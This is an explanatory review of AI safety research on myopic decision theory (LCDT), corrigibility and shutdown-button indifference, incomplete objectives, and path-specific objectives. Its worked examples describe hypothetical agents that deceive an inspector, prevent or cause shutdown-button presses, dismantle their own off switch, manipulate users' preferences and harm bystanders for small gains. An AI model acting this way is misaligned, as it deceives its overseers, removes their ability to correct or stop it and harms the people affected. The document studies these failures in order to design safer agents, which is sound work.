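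Collman proposed always drawing the diagram in this second way. The modeller adds a node directly after the agent's decision to represent its prediction of other agents' future action sets, and routes as many consequences as possible through that node. LCDT treats the node as part of an agent, so it cuts the arrow leading into the node. The agent then derives its beliefs about the kite from the predicted action set. These beliefs are now consistent, because the agent expects its attempt to burn the kite to fail.

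In the example of the colleague's processors, the agent gave itself a 10% chance of taking them. With the new node, it expects a 10% chance of having them whatever it does, because it infers who has them from what the colleague will be able to do. Its own job contributes 9.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 9.01 points and hers contributes 45, for a total of 54.01 either way. Before the change, the agent took the processors. Now it is indifferent, which is an improvement, but it still has no reason to leave them alone.

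The drawback is that most other actions become pointless in the same way. Collman worried that the agent would be left "thinking its actions do almost nothing", and wasn't sure it could still be useful.

He also wrote that he didn't think the change addressed negative side effects in general. He gave no reason, but the plant room example provides one. A visitor can walk through an open door or open a closed one, so the visitor's action set includes going in either way. The robot's choice affects how likely the visitor is to go in, but not the action set. The new node therefore has no effect on the calculation, and the robot still leaves the door open.

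### Planning in a model that is wrong on purpose

Holtman was less troubled by the contradictions than Collman was. He regarded LCDT as a case of what he calls counterfactual planning, in which an agent plans using a deliberately edited model. On this view, the model is inaccurate by design and should be judged by whether its inaccuracy suits the task.

Holtman pictured the planning world in the kite example as containing a person who mimes moving a kite to the left, perhaps holding a rope with nothing on the end. He called this weird rather than incoherent. A causal model always returns a score for every action, however strangely it has been edited. He accepted that the score may be worthless. If the model learned how people behave from ordinary scenes, a person flying a missing kite lies far outside its training data, and acting on its predictions there could be dangerous.

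Collman replied that he shared this worry. He had used "incoherent" to mean only that the model doesn't correspond to any possible world, and he agreed that it would produce answers. They differed mainly over how often those answers would be bad, which neither could estimate without a system to test.

Holtman's own designs edit a different part of the model, the software it shows running inside the agent, and leave the physical world as it is. These planning worlds are more plausible than a world full of mimes, because a machine could run different software.

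In the plant room, this approach would keep the arrow from the door to the visitor, so the robot would count the extra risk of injury and shut the door, as an ordinary causal agent does. It could also lose some of its motive to deceive the inspector. If the robot runs the same program in the planning world whatever the inspector decides, it gains nothing there by talking the inspector out of reprogramming it. But it would keep its motives to influence people for any other purpose, such as persuading a visitor to carry its filters. Holtman proposed his designs for different purposes from LCDT's and didn't present them as a fix for LCDT's side effects.

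Holtman was also unsure that LCDT's kind of inaccuracy removes all deception. His example was a footballer with a stronger left-side shot, facing a goalkeeper who must move before seeing the kick. Suppose a kick to the left scores 60% of the time if the keeper goes left, a kick to the right scores 40% if the keeper goes right, and a kick to the side the keeper leaves open scores 95%. If the agent's prior is that the keeper goes left 80% of the time, it expects to score 67% of the time by kicking left and 84% by kicking right. The agent therefore kicks right, against the keeper's expectation, and Holtman thought this counted as deception.

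Another participant pointed out that LCDT has no link to cut here, since a keeper who moves at the same time can't respond to the kick. Holtman agreed that the example needs repeated games and a keeper who remembers earlier ones. He suggested repairing it by basing the keeper's expectations on a random prior. With an even chance of the keeper going either way, kicking left scores 77.5% of the time and kicking right 67.5%, so the agent always kicks left, and a keeper who knows this can always go left too.

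Changing the prior can't fix the problem in the thought experiment, because any fixed prior cancels out of the comparison. Shimi and Hubinger considered a version in which the agent assumes that others will make whatever decisions are worst for it, but dropped it as too paranoid to be useful. That assumption would also cancel out, so the agent would still make the bad trade.

Holtman still thought LCDT could be useful as one safety mechanism among several. His favorite case was an agent whose reward comes from a sensor while bystanders move around it. If the agent can't anticipate how its actions will affect the bystanders' behavior, it has no motive to manipulate them into helping. Collman had objected to this same loss of foresight.

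### Finding the agents

All of these repairs assume that the model marks agents correctly. Shimi and Hubinger marked the agents themselves in the small decision problems they drew, but a system that learns its own model of the world may not separate agents so clearly. Holtman noted that a single node often represents a large part of the surroundings, including vases, conveyor belts and people. Somebody would have to split the node to separate out the people.

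One commenter expected capable systems to get around the marks. Such a system might accept that it can never influence an agent, but then find inputs to some "deterministic biological neural nets" that make useful things happen. It might also accept that it can't influence its future self, but then change a few logic gates in a processor. Another participant replied that the model ought to know that it has split an agent into parts and still treat the whole as beyond its influence, but nobody explained how to build that in.

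*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* offers some hope that a system could learn to identify agents. Language models may form the concept of an agent by themselves, since they learn from text full of talk about agents. A system could also learn to mark agents by copying people, who tend to see agents everywhere, so it would err on the side of marking too many. Holtman thought even imperfect marking would suppress some manipulation.

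Marking too many things as agents is cautious if the concern is deception but dangerous if the concern is side effects, because each additional mark makes the system ignore another set of consequences. If it marks a smoke alarm as an agent because the alarm seems to decide when to sound, it ignores the effect of covering the alarm on whether it goes off. Failing to mark a person leaves the system with its ordinary reasons both to deceive and to protect them. A designer who worries about both problems therefore cannot be safe by marking either too many things or too few.

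### How later writing uses LCDT

By November 2021, Hubinger was treating LCDT as a proof of concept that a system could just imitate HCH, with no motive to deceive. But he didn't expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, because specifying what an "agent" is makes the rule more complicated than he wanted. He hoped to find a simpler class of systems that care only about their next action, defined by the boundary between the system and the world.

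In the same discussion, Collman asked whether Hubinger had thought further about agents inside the simulation, and got no reply in that thread. Collman agreed that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but he expected it "to be too broken to do anything useful" and couldn't see how to keep the good parts without the rest.

LCDT still comes up as one option among several. In April 2026, Arun's *Recursive forecasting* described a way to get long-range predictions from an AI model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. The model forecasts what it will forecast a month later, and so on, until the last forecast is checked against the actual event. One danger is that a forecast may cause what it predicts. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask the model whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. The model predicts a race, each company decides that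 it can't risk slowing down alone, and the race happens.

Arun mentions models that ignore their forecasts' influence on other agents, such as LCDT, as a possible answer. He adds that such models "have their own problems" and would need some modification, but he doesn't specify the problems or the modification.

Suppose the companies race with probability 0.9 if the model forecasts a race and 0.4 if it forecasts caution, and the model scores a point for being right. An ordinary forecaster expects 0.9 points for predicting a race and 0.6 for predicting caution, so it predicts a race. An LCDT forecaster ignores its forecast's effect on the companies. If its prior gives each forecast an even chance, it puts the probability of a race at 0.65 whichever forecast it makes, so it also predicts a race. It would predict caution only if its prior probability of forecasting a race were below 20%. The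 companies would then race with probability 0.4 instead of 0.9, but the model would not have taken that effect into account.

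## Mathematical results on what an objective leaves out

Collman argued from hypothetical cases that an LCDT agent could do arbitrarily severe harm for a marginal gain. Two theorems make "arbitrarily" precise for other kinds of agents. One concerns a machine whose objective omits something a person values, and the other concerns a machine indifferent to whether anyone presses its off-button.

### An objective with something missing

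*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. She cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes all draw on limited resources, so once those are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as the resources allow.

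In an invented example with two attributes, a machine and the owner's colleague share 32 units of some resource. The owner values the machine's output, x, and the colleague's welfare, y, equally, so her utility is x + y. An output of x uses up 2^x units and a welfare of y uses up 2^y units, which means that each further point costs twice as much as the last. Both start at 4 points, using 16 units each. The machine's objective lists only output, so it takes resources from the colleague:

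| Colleague's welfare | Machine's output | Owner's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.585 | 7.585 |
| 0 | 4.954 | 4.954 |
| −10 | 4.99996 | −5.00004 |
| −100 | just under 5 | about −95 |

The machine's output can never rise by a whole point, because an output of 5 would take all 32 units. The colleague's welfare can fall all the way to its floor. The machine will lower it from −9 to −10 even though this frees only about a thousandth of a unit.

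### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes. This may be tolerable if the lowest value isn't too low. For example, if the colleague's welfare can't go below 0, the owner ends up with 4.954 points instead of 8.

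Their main theorem gives the condition under which the result must be worse for the person than any level of utility she names. For every level u, the set of states that are feasible and worth at least u to her must be compact, which here means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute has a low enough floor, optimising the objective eventually takes her utility below u. Conversely, without compactness, some incomplete objective lets the robot succeed completely while her utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

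The example with u = 7 illustrates the proof. Among the feasible states worth at least 7 to the owner, the highest output is about 4.771, with the colleague's welfare at about 2.229. Lowering her welfare to 2 frees enough of the resource to raise output to 4.807, but the owner's utility drops to 6.807. The machine's best states therefore lie outside the acceptable set, and a machine that keeps improving its objective must leave it. The same argument works for every u, provided the floor is low enough to allow the reduction in welfare.

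Compactness fails if the machine can trade the colleague's welfare for output at a constant rate. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 8 instead. The machine can then turn each point of the colleague's welfare into one point of output, and the owner's utility stays at 8 even if the colleague is ruined. The theorem measures harm to the person who sets the objective, so it covers harm to anyone else only as far as she cares about them.

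Trades usually get worse as they continue, because returns diminish or costs rise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture both effects in an attribute's "sensitivity", which is roughly the utility the person gains by spending one more unit of resource on it. One of their sufficient conditions for compactness is that sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

One example of the model is a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the designer's utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens with any other pair of the four. Someone who checked early would therefore think the incomplete objective was working.

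This supports a narrower claim than Collman's suggestion that LCDT agents would behave unacceptably for almost all goals. Harm is unavoidable in the model because every attribute competes for the same resources and the robot increases its objective as far as it can. A robot that stopped at an output of 4.5 would leave the colleague's welfare at about 3.2.

### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to hold every omitted attribute constant. If the objective values the listed attributes as the person does, any gain in the robot's objective is then an equal gain for her. In the example, the machine could use spare units but couldn't take any from the colleague. But a designer who left an attribute out may not know it exists, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set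 of things. Impact penalties are an attempt to do this.

The other remedy is to let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and either send a new objective or switch the robot off. This does not by itself guarantee that she benefits from the robot. In the worst case, the robot raises a listed attribute at a rate of ε and lowers an omitted one at a rate of 1/ε. If ε is 0.001, it lowers the omitted attribute by a thousand points in the time it takes to raise the listed one by a thousandth of a point. The person's safest choice is then to switch the robot off immediately, which leaves her with no benefit.

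Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add an assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never disturbs an attribute more than its gain requires. The person can then benefit by listing the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the objective and updating the list as sensitivities change. In the example, when output is 4.585 and welfare is 3, a little more resource raises welfare three times as much as it would raise output. An owner who can list only one attribute should therefore switch the objective to welfare. The robot then moves back towards 4 points each, where the two sensitivities are equal and the switch is no longer guaranteed to benefit her. She must check often enough to stop it there, or it will keep raising welfare and reduce output too far.

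Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the person lists the most and least sensitive attributes at each update, and the robot holds all the others constant, the process converges on the best outcome for her.

These guarantees depend on the person seeing the whole state of the world and knowing how much she values each part of it while the robot is still moving slowly. Efficiency is also a strong assumption, because the robot's objective does not penalize wasting a colleague's resources. The restraint must come from elsewhere in the design. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the robot must also leave the person able to change its objective.

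### An omission compared with a cut link

The owner in the example can correct her machine by adding the colleague's welfare to its objective. If the objective is x + y, the machine stays at 4 points each, which is the highest total that 32 units allow. The same correction doesn't work on an LCDT agent if the colleague's welfare depends entirely on the colleague's own decisions, just as a heavier penalty for injury didn't work on the plant-room robot.

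Telling the agent to hold her welfare constant also fails, because in its edited model none of its actions affects her welfare. But an LCDT agent whose objective includes her welfare still counts direct harm to her, such as a crate dropped on her foot, while a machine whose objective omits her welfare ignores it.

### The button that nobody protects

A machine's objective can be updated only if the machine accepts correction, but a machine that maximises almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI would have a motive to take control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong proposes making it indifferent to the detonation. The entry *Utility indifference* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, sets the more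 ambitious aim that the AI should also have a motive to preserve its off switch.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a mathematical model in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set. If it is too low, the agent gains by preventing a press, and if it is too high, by causing one, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm the programmers.

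They therefore consider a correction that adjusts itself. Let N(a) be the utility the agent expects from its normal task if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. Let S(a) be what it expects from a separate shutdown objective if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction:

f(a) = N(a) − S(a)

With the correction N(a) − S(a) added, the agent's expected utility after a press is S(a) + N(a) − S(a), which equals N(a), the same as without a press. The agent therefore ranks its actions by N(a) alone and won't give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards.

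S(a) has cancelled out, which creates a problem. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose normal operation earns 100 points, writing a routine that halts the machines when someone presses the shutdown button loses 1 point, and leaving them running after the button is pressed loses a million.

| | Skip the routine | Write the routine |
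| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody presses the button | 100 | 99 |
| Somebody presses it, before the correction | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| Correction | +1,000,100 | +99 |
| Somebody presses it, after the correction | 100 | 99 |

The agent skips the routine even if someone will almost certainly press the button. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent accepts any loss in shutdown utility, however large, in exchange for any gain in normal utility.

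Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that an AI might also find another use for the physical or computational resources of its shutdown button. He analyses a small game in which the reward for shutting down equals what the AI would expect to get by continuing from the point where the button works. The AI lets the person shut it down if bypassing the button would slightly reduce its reward, but bypasses the button if doing so would slightly increase it. In 5% of cases, the person then loses 50 points because of a fault in the AI's reward function, and no strategy open to the person yields a positive average result.

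Indifference removes both the motive to attack the button and the motive to protect it, because both require the agent's score to depend on whether the button works. LCDT likewise removes an agent's motives to influence other people's decisions.

The correction doesn't remove every motive to interfere with the button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails. Since N(a) is calculated as if the button isn't pressed, building the arm excludes tails from the calculation and raises the agent's score from 5 to 10.

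### Putting the motive back

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman, who later took part in the LCDT debate, tried to restore the motive to protect shutdown. Holtman argues that the negative result depends partly on where the model places the agent's reward function. Soares and colleagues put it outside the modelled world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to guard it. Holtman puts it inside the modelled world and changes the correction.

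Suppose normal operation is worth 100 points from now on and the intended shutdown behaviour is worth 30. If the agent rewrites its shutdown goal, its behaviour after the shutdown button is pressed will be worth only 10 by the original goal. Holtman's correction still adds the 100 points for normal operation and subtracts the 30 for the intended behaviour, so the total after a press is 10 + 100 − 30 = 80, instead of the 100 the agent would get by keeping the goal. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its shutdown goal as long as there is some chance of a press.

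The correction gives the agent no reason to protect the equipment that shutdown requires. If the agent loses equipment and the best possible shutdown behaviour falls to 10 points, the correction subtracts only 10, and the total is still 100. Holtman shows this in a simulated car factory, where pressing the button means the agent should switch from petrol to electric cars. Electric production will be disabled at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3 to prevent it. The indifferent agent keeps the car, and after step 10 it produces nothing.

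He fixes this with a penalty of 10,000 points whenever an agent with the shutdown goal could no longer earn at least 5 points. The agent then gives up the car. The penalty applies in the same way before and after a press, so the agent has no reason to lobby for an earlier or later one. A cruder fix, which applies only 90% of the correction, makes the agent lobby again. The agent builds a second assembly line that it can stop, but also spends resources on delaying the press.

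The penalty discourages only outcomes that the shutdown goal measures. Holtman's agent avoids building an unstoppable production line that makes whole petrol cars, but it has no such reason to avoid one that makes only petrol engines, because the goal counts only finished cars. The part of the objective meant to provide safety therefore also omits an attribute, the engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subordinates they can redirect, for their own reasons, but he would welcome further safeguards.

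The agent can also still interfere with the physical button. In the simulation, it presses or disables the button if doing so raises output by 1%, and leaves it alone if doing so lowers output by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to disable. For example, the machine could continue its normal task only while it receives signed messages from a control centre. Disabling the button would then require breaking the encryption or attacking the centre.

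A large enough gain can outweigh the agent's motive to preserve its reward function. In the simulation, the agent agrees to remove its correction when offered six free petrol cars. An extra penalty of 10,000 points raises that number to 5,006. Holtman warns that an agent with too large a penalty might devote extensive resources to protection against giant meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatens to alter its reward function. Soares and colleagues had earlier raised a similar problem. An agent told to put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else could waste valuable resources on checking it repeatedly.

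Holtman proves that his agent meets all the requirements that Soares and colleagues set if it can keep its reward function intact and designers take physical precautions with the stop button. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), he still lists an agent that takes its stop button apart for spare parts among the concerns in the literature. He reports that extra safety layers can reduce some of the listed risks, but that others are much harder to handle.

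Some later definitions of the shutdown problem leave out maintenance of the shutdown mechanism. The philosopher Thornley defined the problem in 2024 as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a more general shutdown request and drops the ban on causing one, but excludes the repair and preservation of safety measures. An agent that dismantles its button for the copper isn't trying to prevent a press, so it could satisfy Thornley's definition and still leave its operators without a button.

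## Path-specific objectives: removing the motive but not the effect

The agent that dismantles its shutdown button for the copper has nothing in its calculation that counts against doing so. Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed in 2022, likewise give an agent no reason to avoid disturbing any part of the world that its designers select. LCDT cuts an agent's influence on every decision, whereas path-specific objectives let designers choose which paths to cut. Farquhar and colleagues also state when the cut is safe, and they tested their proposal in simulations. Nobody in the LCDT debate ran such tests.

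### Ignoring one channel

An early version of the idea also involved a shutdown button. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, developed a suggestion by Chris Olah into a formula. The agent picks its action at random from some mix d, and scores each action a by

V(a; d) = Σ P(b; d) × U(a, b)

Here b is a possible state of the channel, such as "somebody presses the button". P(b; d) is the probability of that state when the agent acts according to the mix, and U(a, b) is the expected utility of action a if the channel were in state b regardless of the action. Switching to another action doesn't change P(b; d), so influencing the channel doesn't raise an action's score. Taylor accepts a mix only if, under that mix, no action scores higher than the actions in it.

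In her example, the agent has four actions:

| Action | What really happens to the button | Utility given a press | Utility given no press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down immediately | Nobody presses it | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The agent presses it | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 0 | 9 |

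No single action passes the test. An agent certain to make paperclips expects the button to be pressed, in which case it would do better to shut down. An agent certain to shut down expects no press, in which case it would do better to make paperclips. The only mix that passes combines these two actions, with equal probability under these payoffs. Each then scores 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5, so the agent leaves the button alone.

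That was the aim, but as a result the agent never gets any of the 5 points it expects. Half the time it shuts down although nobody pressed the button, and half the time it makes paperclips and people do press it. Both outcomes are worth 0.

A commenter found that the agent also disregards evidence about the channel, which is another drawback. Suppose a coin decides whether somebody will press the button, and the agent can see the coin. Paperclips are worth something only if there is a press, and staples only if there isn't. The agent should choose based on the coin, but it always makes whichever product is worth more, because its score uses an even chance of a press whatever the coin shows. Another participant replied that this is what ignoring a channel means. The commenter had hoped for an agent that could notice signs of an approaching shutdown and limit the damage, without trying to influence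 the button.

### Delicate and stable parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues begin with why designers might want an agent to ignore a channel. They call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate action). A person's political beliefs might be an example. Few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its software should promote, and software that tries to change beliefs could do a lot of damage.

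A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of the outcomes, or nobody the designers would trust to describe it. The reward may be unenforceable. For example, if the delicate thing is the file that stores the reward function, an agent that rewrites the file can also delete the penalty for rewriting it. The reward may be illegal, because a program that deliberately moves an asset's price may be manipulating the market. Designers may also leave something out of the reward on purpose, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

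If the designers can't specify what they want, they can still remove the agent's reason to interfere with the delicate thing. But this keeps that thing safe only if it is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a thing to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure on the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also point out that requiring a user to type out a command to delete a set of files prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants the files gone.

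### Holding part of the world still

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by comparing two cases. In the first, the agent takes its best action. In the second, it takes the same action, but the variable in question turns out as it would have after some other action. If expected utility differs between the two cases, the agent has a motive to influence that variable. For example, the plant-room robot that counts injuries shuts the door, which gives an expected utility of −2. If it shut the door and visitors still went in as often as they do when it is open, its expected utility would be −51, so it has a motive to influence the visitor's decision.

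The graphical test for such a motive looks for a directed path from the agent's decision through the variable to its utility. A path-specific objective removes that path from the calculation:

Score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

Here a is the action being scored, Z is the delicate part of the world and ā is a default action. Z(ā) is how Z would have turned out after the default action, which Farquhar and colleagues call its natural distribution. The same Z(ā) goes into the score of every action, so the agent can't raise its score by changing Z. All other consequences follow from a in the usual way. If the task has several steps, the designers must also assume a policy for the agent's later actions.

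Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the natural distribution. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate part would develop if the agent followed a policy that the designers trust. If the designers can't simulate that, they can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes by itself, or assume it keeps its present value. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is considering, or the agent will again have a motive to influence the delicate part.

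Unlike LCDT, path-specific objectives let designers treat the inspector's decision as delicate and the visitor's as ordinary. The plant-room robot would then shut the door to keep visitors safe, but would have no incentive to impress the inspector. If designers declared the visitor's decision delicate too, with leaving the door open as the default, the robot would score −50 for leaving it open and −51 for shutting it. It would therefore leave the door open, as an LCDT robot does. A visitor near an open door isn't stable, so declaring the visitor's decision delicate makes the visitor less safe.

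Designers can't use the control-incentive test to decide which paths to cut. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about people's power to override AI agents, notes that an agent can influence a person's decision through honest conduct or through manipulation. Both routes run through what the person observes, so the test gives the same result for both. Only a path-specific analysis separates them, and a path-specific objective can then exclude the manipulative route. But the diagram doesn't show whether the agent can take that route or would gain from it, so designers need separate evidence on both points.

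Designers usually can't measure the score by experiment when the task has more than one step. Suppose a recommender system shows a user an article about football instead of one about gardening. The article affects what the user clicks next, which the objective should count, and also the user's interests, which it should hold at their natural value. To compute the score, designers would need the clicks of a user who has just read about football but whose interests developed as if the article had been about gardening. No such user exists, though a programmer can create one in a simulation by setting the variables by hand. Outside a simulation, designers must rely on assumptions about cause and effect that they can't fully check.

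### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10 points, but a person is blocking it, next to a river. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing by itself but opens the short way.

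An ordinary agent pushes the person out of the way, takes the short way and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and, in this example, holds it fixed at "on the path". In its calculation, the short way stays blocked even after a push, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way for 1 point. An LCDT agent ignores only its influence on decisions, so it would still count the effect of a push on the person's position.

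The path-specific agent still responds to the person's actual position. In a second version, it has a 10% chance at each step of acting at random, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then takes the short way, since the person is already in the river. It averages 1.43 points by its own reward, or 0.9 if an 11-point penalty for barging is included. Farquhar and colleagues think this responsiveness is often what designers want. The environment has no action for pulling the person out, and the agent's reward wouldn't favour using one.

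The result depends on the push being useful to the agent only for opening the short way. An example that isn't in the paper would be a third route along the riverbank, worth 1.1 points and so narrow that anyone who takes it knocks the person into the water.

| Plan | Where the person ends up | Ordinary reward | Path-specific score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long way | On the path | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then short way | In the river | 10 | 0 |
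| Riverbank route | In the river | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The path-specific agent refuses to push the person into the river for a gain of 9 points, but it takes the riverbank route for a gain of 0.1 and knocks the person in every time. The route earns 1.1 points whether or not the person falls, so holding the person's position fixed doesn't change its score, and the agent has no motive to knock the person in.

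A penalty on the outcome doesn't help. If the designers subtract 11 points whenever the person is in the river, the calculation still has the person safely on the path, so the penalty never applies. Collman described the same trade-off for LCDT, but here it affects only the part of the world that the designers declared delicate.

An ordinary agent with the 11-point penalty would avoid the river by taking the long way, which scores 1, compared with −1 for barging and −9.9 for the riverbank route. So if designers can put a number on a harm, they do better to leave it in the calculation. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a penalty would work in their simple setting, and intend their method for things that nobody knows how to score. For such things, the only protection against the riverbank route is stability, which a person on a narrow bank lacks.

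### A test bed for hidden motives

For a larger experiment, they used a simulated news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Krueger and colleagues studied which training methods lead a system rewarded for predicting clicks to change its users instead of improving its predictions.

Krueger and colleagues started with a small game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The learner is set to consider only the present round, so it should always defect. Krueger and colleagues count steady defection as a pass because it shows that the learner isn't giving up points now to gain more in a future it was supposed to ignore. But steady defection also does a small harm to the learner's later self, since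 each defection gains half a point now and loses a whole point one round later. A learner that passes the test therefore averages −0.5 per round, while steady cooperation would average 0.

Simple learners almost always passed. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best periodically replace the worst. Each learner still considered only the present round, but selection favored those whose earlier cooperation was paying off. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, failed even without selection. Although the researchers set it to ignore the future, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its present move tended to match its previous one, so it overestimated the value of cooperating.

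In the recommender simulation, each user belongs to a type with its own interests and loyalty to the service. At each step, the program draws a user, more often from loyal types, the system chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. The simulation is designed so that interest in the top article's topic always rises, while loyalty rises or falls with how much the user liked the article.

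Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system might show no sign of the problem.

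Their remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the small game, except in some small populations where cooperation still reached 20%, but it didn't work in the recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues later suggested that it failed because learners eventually return to environments they have already altered, so rotation only weakens the motive, and because the copies drift apart over time.

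### Slower drift, but still drift

Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments, and repeated it with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They applied the path-specific objective when selecting recommenders. Every ten steps, the program ranked the recommenders by how well they would have done if users' interests had followed the natural distribution, and replaced the worst.

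With the objective, the interests drifted less by the end of training than they did without it. All three ways of estimating the natural distribution gave similar results, though simulating a default policy, in this case random recommendations, worked slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and the extra computation added less than 15% to training time. Rotating the learners, the earlier remedy, looked better at first, mostly because it slowed learning, but it eventually led to more drift.

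Users' interests still shifted a good deal. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it repeatedly shows people the same topics, which narrows their interests even if it has no motive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the motive doesn't guarantee safety when the delicate thing is unstable.

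The experiment tests only the objective, because its programmers set the rule that attention always increases users' interest. A different rule would have produced more drift or none. The experiment shows that the objective removes one source of drift with little downside, but not how much of the drift on a real platform comes from that source.

Krueger and colleagues had already warned that removing a system's motive to change people's preferences doesn't prevent the change. They still often preferred removing that motive to giving the system a motive to keep preferences as they are, since good arguments and evidence also change people's minds. Impact penalties, which discourage an agent from changing the world, risk giving it a motive to keep preferences as they are.

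### Influence without a motive

The puzzle-box comparison assumes that an agent with no motive to open the box will press on it more or less at random. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that such an agent's influence can be systematic. In their example, an AI picks each new player's first opponent in a mobile game and tries to increase what the player spends. If a superior opponent beats the player with a showy weapon, the player may overrate that weapon and buy it.

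Suppose the AI can choose an opponent with a longsword or one with a mace, and that players can buy the longsword for 5 coins or the mace for 8 (the prices are invented). Players start out knowing that the two weapons are equally good. A player who loses to the longsword still ranks them equally and buys the cheaper one, but a player who loses to the mace overrates it and buys it. To remove the AI's motive for changing the player's ranking, the designers have it predict purchases as if that ranking had never changed.

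But the defeat also teaches the player how to use the weapon. To score the mace opponent, the AI must predict what a player would buy if they had learned to fight with a mace but still ranked the two weapons equally. Its data includes no such player, and two explanations of past purchases fit that data perfectly. If the AI attributes the purchases to the ranking, it predicts 5 coins for both opponents and has no reason to prefer the mace opponent. If it attributes them to what the player learned, it predicts 8 coins and picks the mace opponent every time, just as it would have without the designers' change.

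More data is only a partial solution. The AI might eventually meet a few players who learned to use the mace without overrating it, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then plan its approach to everyone based on the artist's behaviour.

One of the researchers who had proposed control incentives agreed in the discussion that the absence of an incentive doesn't make something safe from influence, and said they had added the word "instrumental" to the name partly to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than ordinary side effects, because the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating the person on purpose. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues gave their own example, in which the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalise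 them. They acknowledge that stability is a matter of degree and hard to prove, although one example is enough to prove instability.

Holtman, who had proposed related designs, gave another example in the same discussion to show what the method can still achieve. A website suggests up to five posts in turn, stopping if the user ignores one. The user follows each suggestion about cats with probability 0.5. For pandas the probability is 0.4, but a user who reads one panda post will then like pandas enough to follow every later panda suggestion. Suggesting pandas brings 2 clicks on average, and suggesting cats brings 0.97. An agent that calculates as if the user's opinions never changed expects only 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it suggests cats and leaves the user's opinion of pandas alone. If every available post changed opinions, however, the user's opinions would change whatever the agent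 chose. Holtman also doubted that a real service could work out a person's original opinions from clicks, because each click may already reflect what the service showed before.

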